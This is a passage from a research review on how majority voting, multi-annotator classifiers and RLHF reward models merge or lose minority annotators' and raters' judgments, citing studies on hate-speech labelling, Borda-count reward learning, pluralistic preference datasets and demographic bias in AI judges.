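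Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest effect sizes, in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. They calculated how much of the variation among ratings of the same text lies between demographic groups. No single characteristic explained more than 1.7% of that variation in DICES, 2.6% in the offensiveness data that Maurer's team used, or 6.2% in D3CODE. Pairs of annotators agreed 63% to 71% of the time overall, depending on the dataset, and belonging to the same group changed that by at most 3.1 percentage points.

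Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that effects of this size are easier to see in groups than in individuals. They treat a person's rating as the sum of the text's typical rating, a shift shared by the person's group, and a personal remainder. Averaging over *n* members of a group divides the variance of the personal remainder by *n* but leaves the shared shift intact. Consistent with this, telling language models about annotators' demographics and asking them to reason about it hardly changed the models' accuracy on individuals (58.8%, against 58.7% without), but reduced their mean squared error in estimating the share of a group that would find a text offensive from 0.263 to 0.235. That is still poor, since guessing 50% every time would give an error of at most 0.25.

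The models were also bad at spotting the texts on which a group would depart from its usual pattern. The best version was less than four percentage points better than chance. In one case, the model correctly predicted that an annotator from Japan would object to a post on a historically sensitive topic for Japan, even though annotators from Japan were generally less likely than others to find texts offensive.

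This suggests that the 2021 study's sentiment texts were poorly suited to revealing racial differences, since they were probably about ageing and racial groups had little reason to label them differently.

### Small effects and lost votes

A group can be outvoted on items that matter to it even when demographics predict individuals' labels poorly. Suppose a fifth of the annotators belong to one group, which differs from everyone else on 35 of 350 conversations. On each of those 35, 70% of the group but only 30% of everyone else find the chatbot's reply unsafe. Overall, 38% of annotators find each reply unsafe, so a majority vote labels all 35 safe, even though most of the group disagrees.

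This group would barely show up in the statistics. If the other conversations are about as contested, group membership explains 1.1% of the variation among ratings of the same conversation. Pairs from the same group agree 1.6 percentage points more often than mixed pairs. Knowing each person's group would make guesses of individual ratings 0.8 percentage points more accurate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found similar figures in real data. The example shows only that a group can be outvoted repeatedly even when membership does little to predict ratings. The disagreements that Oesterling and colleagues found suggest that this happens in DICES, though chance makes it hard to say how often.

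Munir and colleagues go much further, calling majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination" and writing that it typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. Their thematic review groups papers by the problems they discuss and does not pool their measurements, so it cannot show how common or how large the harm is. The most striking figure they cite comes from Gordon and colleagues, who found that changing the make-up of a simulated jury altered 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic. That is good evidence that the choice of annotators matters, but the percentage depends on which juries one compares.

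The evidence also does not show that majority votes generally default to men's views. A majority vote favours the larger group in the annotator pool, and in DICES women outnumbered men. Munir and colleagues reject age, gender and race as stand-ins for lived experience, which fits the finding that these characteristics predict little about individuals.

Their case is stronger for very small groups. They cite a finding that 42% of experiments drop minorities before the analysis because there are too few of them. Mohammadi and colleagues removed 69 of their 725 annotators for having rare characteristics, including the only three who described themselves as Middle Eastern. The small effects that researchers report come from groups large enough to analyse, so they are least informative about the annotators with the fewest votes.

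## Does keeping individual labels recover the lost views, in classifiers and in human feedback?

Even when developers keep every annotator's answers, a minority view can disappear when they train a model on those answers or when they turn the model's predictions into a decision.

### One prediction per annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran also built a multi-annotator model, which predicts each annotator's label separately (*Dealing with Disagreements*, 2021). The model uses BERT, an early language model, to turn a post into a list of numbers. A separate output layer for each annotator then converts those numbers into a prediction of that annotator's label. Each output layer learns only from the posts its annotator labelled, while BERT, which all the layers share, learns from everyone's. For a new post, the model predicts every annotator's label and takes the majority as its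 final answer.

On the Gab hate-speech data, this model predicted the majority label better than an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 59.49, against 57.32 for the ordinary classifier. When it marked a post hateful, the majority label agreed more often (59% precision against 50%), but it found fewer of the posts that most annotators called hateful (60% recall against 69%).

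This gain doesn't show that the model predicted dissenters' labels better, because it was measured against the majority label. The team also compared the predictions for each annotator with that annotator's own labels, which gave an F1 of 63.20, but they don't report how well the ordinary classifier matched individual annotators' labels.

The multi-annotator model had the higher score on only two of the six emotions, joy and sadness. Some annotators had labelled so few comments that they gave the model no positive examples of some emotions. When the team kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 comments each, the model had the higher score on four emotions, though the two approaches' scores still largely overlapped across repeated runs.

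A classifier trained on individual annotators' labels was better at finding contested posts. The spread of its predictions tracked real disagreement more closely than two standard measures of a classifier's confidence did, on hate speech and on nearly every test of emotions. Moderators could use that spread to decide which posts a person should review. But a simpler model, which the researchers trained to predict the amount of disagreement on Gab posts, did about as well, and it needs only the distribution of labels for each post, not who gave them.

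### Why the majority view comes back

Separate outputs appear to have failed in a later test on another dataset. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used HateXplain, in which three annotators labelled each of 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. They trained a model with a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. On posts where annotators disagreed, this model's accuracy was 0.545, compared with 0.579 for a classifier trained on majority labels. On disputed posts in the "offensive" category, its accuracy was 0.245, compared with 0.454 for the majority-label classifier.

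Muhumuza and colleagues don't state which label they counted as correct, but it was evidently the majority label, since they place each disputed post in a single category. A prediction that matched the outvoted annotator's label therefore counted as an error. Lower accuracy on these posts could mean that the predictions reflected minority views better, worse or equally well.

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz report that predictions on disputed posts matched an outvoted annotator 29.1% of the time with the ordinary classifier and 30.7% with separate outputs, which is almost no change. They also write that roughly 70% of predictions followed the majority, which conflicts with accuracies of 55% to 58%. The 70% seems to come from subtracting the minority share from 100%. But with three possible labels, a classifier can also choose one that no annotator gave, and this seems to have happened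 on about 13% to 15% of disputed posts.

So little changed partly because the program averaged its outputs' probabilities, which Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge can erase minority predictions that individual outputs have learned. Suppose five of 18 annotators would call a post hateful, and the program has learned this well, giving "hateful" a probability of 90% for each of the five and 20% for each of the other 13. The average is 39%, so the final answer is "not hateful".

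Averaging can even leave the five worse off than an ordinary vote. If three annotators drawn at random from the 18 had labelled the post, there would have been a 17% chance that at least two of them came from the five, whose view would then have become the label. Combining predictions for all 18 removes that chance.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes this final step. It also models every annotator, but the user chooses whose predictions count, for instance by reserving half the seats on a simulated jury for members of the group that a post attacks. This requires sociodemographic information, which HateXplain lacks, so Muhumuza and colleagues could not test it. Demographics only weakly predict a new annotator's labels, but that matters less here because the jurors are models of actual annotators, although a group with few annotators still supplies few jurors.

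Annotators who vote alike can be grouped without demographic information. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, measured agreement between each pair of annotators, sorted them into clusters, usually three, and trained one output per cluster. Each cluster gets one vote regardless of size, which helps a small cluster, although the others can still outvote it. On 13 hate-speech datasets, the best version had an average F1 of 73.9, compared with 61.2 for training on majority labels.

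Part of that advantage comes from baselines that failed to learn. On the Gab data, the majority-trained classifier scored 47.4, almost exactly what a program would get by calling every post "not hateful". On sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin and Mozambican Portuguese, the baseline also scored about as well as a program that always gives the most common answer. Belay and colleagues also judged every method against the majority label, so even a sound improvement would not show that minority views were preserved.

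A classifier can instead predict how annotators' opinions divide and leave the decision for later. In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on soft labels, which give a probability for each answer instead of naming a single winner. On hate speech, abuse, irony and political stance, these classifiers predicted the distribution of annotators' answers more closely than classifiers trained on single labels did. Soft labels do not record who dissented, so a user cannot later give particular annotators more weight.

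### How a reward model merges its raters

To train a chatbot, developers show raters a prompt with two or more answers and ask which one they prefer. They train a reward model on these preferences to score answers, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The 2021 study didn't test preference data, so its measurements are not direct evidence about RLHF. The study is relevant by analogy, since majority voting and reward model training both merge different people's judgments.

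In preference data, often only one person judges a given pair of answers, so no vote takes place. The merging happens when the reward model learns. The usual method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

The formula has no term for the rater. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B. The scores that best fit their choices differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Anyone who knows this difference can calculate the 60–40 split, so the minority's share is not lost at this stage.

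The split can nearly disappear when developers train the language model against these scores. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, calculated as a weight times the KL divergence. At the optimum, each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(score/weight) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the model starts out giving A and B equally often and the weight is 0.1, the odds of A become e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A about 98% of the time. With a weight of 1, it would give A 60% of the time, matching the raters.

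Real training may stop well short of this optimum, and a reward model scores many prompts at once, so the 98% shows the direction of the effect, not its usual size. The same gap of 0.405 would also result if every rater were undecided and picked A 60% of the time. In that case, a model that nearly always gave A would override nobody's firm preference. Only repeated choices by identifiable raters can distinguish this case from a split between raters with firm preferences.

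### Reward learning as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on raters with different preferences ranks answers by Borda count, which here is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to another candidate. With more than two answers, this ranking can differ from majority rule. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the candidates and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores.

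Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Since 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, A's average is 60%. Only 40% prefer B to A, but everyone prefers B to C, so B's average is 70%. The reward model therefore ranks the minority's favourite, B, first, although most raters prefer A to either alternative. If the developers had not included C, A would have ranked first.

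Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the result also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely ranked B last, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

Borda count doesn't account for how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to rank that information low, which helps most users slightly but badly harms the few who need it. They also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons between answers. Adding rater identifiers would show who preferred which answer, but not how strongly, because raters only choose between two answers.

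Their partial remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was, affects the judgments. They can also train the language model on a score near the bottom of the range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly reject.

The test used a dataset that mixed two instructions, one to prefer helpful answers and one to prefer harmless ones. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time. The best cautious version did so 13.4% of the time, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This does not show that the method protects a minority of raters, because the hidden difference in the test was the instruction, not the kind of person.

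### Do reward models fit minority raters worse?

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured the gap directly, using simulated users. In one test, 500 users each favoured one of five writing styles. One style had 60% of the users, another had 25%, and three minority styles had 5% each. In the other test, 100 users each weighted the scores of ten existing reward models differently, and the minority was the 15% of users whose preferences the others shared least. The table shows how often three kinds of reward model picked the answer the user preferred.

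| Reward model | Writing styles: minority | Writing styles: majority | Weighted scores: minority | Weighted scores: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, same scores for everyone | 31.5% | 78.8% | 56.7% | 87.9% |
| Personalised (P-RLHF) | 69.7% | 78.4% | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 91.1% |

The standard model did worse than chance for users with minority styles, largely because of the experiment's design. Each test pair compared the user's favourite style with one of the other four, chosen at random. A model that ranked the styles perfectly by popularity would be right for minority users only 25% of the time, since their favourite would lose to both popular styles and tie with the other two. The experiment shows how badly one set of scores can serve people who want opposite things, but it doesn't show how often real raters differ so sharply.

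Giving the personalised model each user's identity and some past choices closed much of the gap. Two other personalised methods did no better than the standard model for the minority on the weighted scores, and one did much worse, at 34%. PAFO trains a specialist model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce the specialists' judgments. Even so, a gap of 16 percentage points remained on the weighted scores. Zhao and colleagues list the lack of a human audit as a limitation.

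Evidence from real raters is less direct. For PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a reward model on part of PRISM and tested it on 278 people whose ratings were not used in training. The model picked the answer they preferred 64% of the time, but Raj does not report whether it did worse for people with unusual preferences.

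Raj then adjusted the scores to each rater's habits, since some people use the whole scale from 0 to 100 and others only part of it. He mixed each person's pattern with the average pattern, relying more on the average when they had given few ratings. This cut the error in predicting ratings by 8.6%. In a separate comparison, accuracy on choices between answers stayed at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting a person's scale doesn't change which answer scores higher. The adjustment corrects for raters who mark generously or harshly, but it cannot recover a rater's preference for the lower-scored answer.

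Demographics again predicted individual differences poorly. Raj compared these personal adjustments with six characteristics, including age, education and politics. Only the link between gender and people's baseline scores remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender accounted for 1.8% of the variation in those scores.

Individual preferences, like labels, are noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found inconsistent judgments in about 55% of 43,933 very similar pairs from PRISM. Some of this inconsistency may be reasonable, because PRISM's ratings cover several qualities of an answer at once.

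### What preference datasets reveal about raters

PRISM links each rating to a stable rater identifier and a demographic profile. Many preference datasets include much less information about their raters. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset behind the test of helpful and harmless answers, each record contains only a conversation, two replies and a mark for the one the rater preferred.

In 2025 Meta researchers released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with many conversations per rater. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, so voting rules can be compared on the same items. Raters also explained 44% of their choices in words, which can help distinguish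 a considered objection from a mistake.

*Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of how reward models treat African American Language, reported "limited visibility" into who annotates most reward datasets.

Keeping rater identifiers cannot recover a preference that raters had no chance to express. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries and compared their choices with the answers of 21 language models. People differed widely over traditional and secular values, for example, while almost all the models' English answers leaned secular. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers from one model included an answer with traditional values. A grieving person who wanted a religious reply may therefore see four secular ones, and her choice among them would not show that preference.

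When the team asked a model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, instead of generating each one independently, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. For preference data, the choice of which answers to show therefore comes before the choice of raters or of a rule for merging their ratings.

### Replacing raters with AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of human raters. This leaves no individual human labels to keep, and the model's biases replace those of the annotator pool. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 openly available models on rating how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. They compared the probabilities each model gave to five possible ratings with the distribution of human ratings in each demographic group.

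When the models weren't told whose view to take, their ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Among models trained to follow instructions, the average difference in fit between White and Black annotators was equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one step on the five-point scale. The difference shrank when the team matched the number of annotators per group, but the order of the groups stayed the same. Running such a model a thousand times would not add the views of a thousand people.

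Telling the judge to answer as a member of a group did not fix this. For instruction-trained models, a Black profile moved ratings of offensiveness further from those of actual Black annotators. These annotators rated texts 0.052 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. A female profile raised them by 0.039, although women's ratings were almost the same as everyone's. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce an expectation about the group, and they warn against using such prompts instead of recruiting members of the group. They tested ratings of single texts, so the size of the bias may differ when an AI judge chooses between two chatbot answers.

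### When a product needs one answer

A fair argument for single labels is that a product must sometimes act on one answer. A moderation system has to either remove a post or leave it up, even when annotators disagree. Individual labels let a company calculate how many posts it would remove under different rules, such as a majority vote, a jury weighted towards the people a post attacks, or removal when a quarter of annotators object. The company still has to decide which mistakes are worse and defend that decision to the people it overrules.

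A chatbot often has more freedom because it can give different answers to different people. The college adviser in Siththaranjan and colleagues' example could ask students whether they need financial help before deciding whether to mention the Pell Grant.
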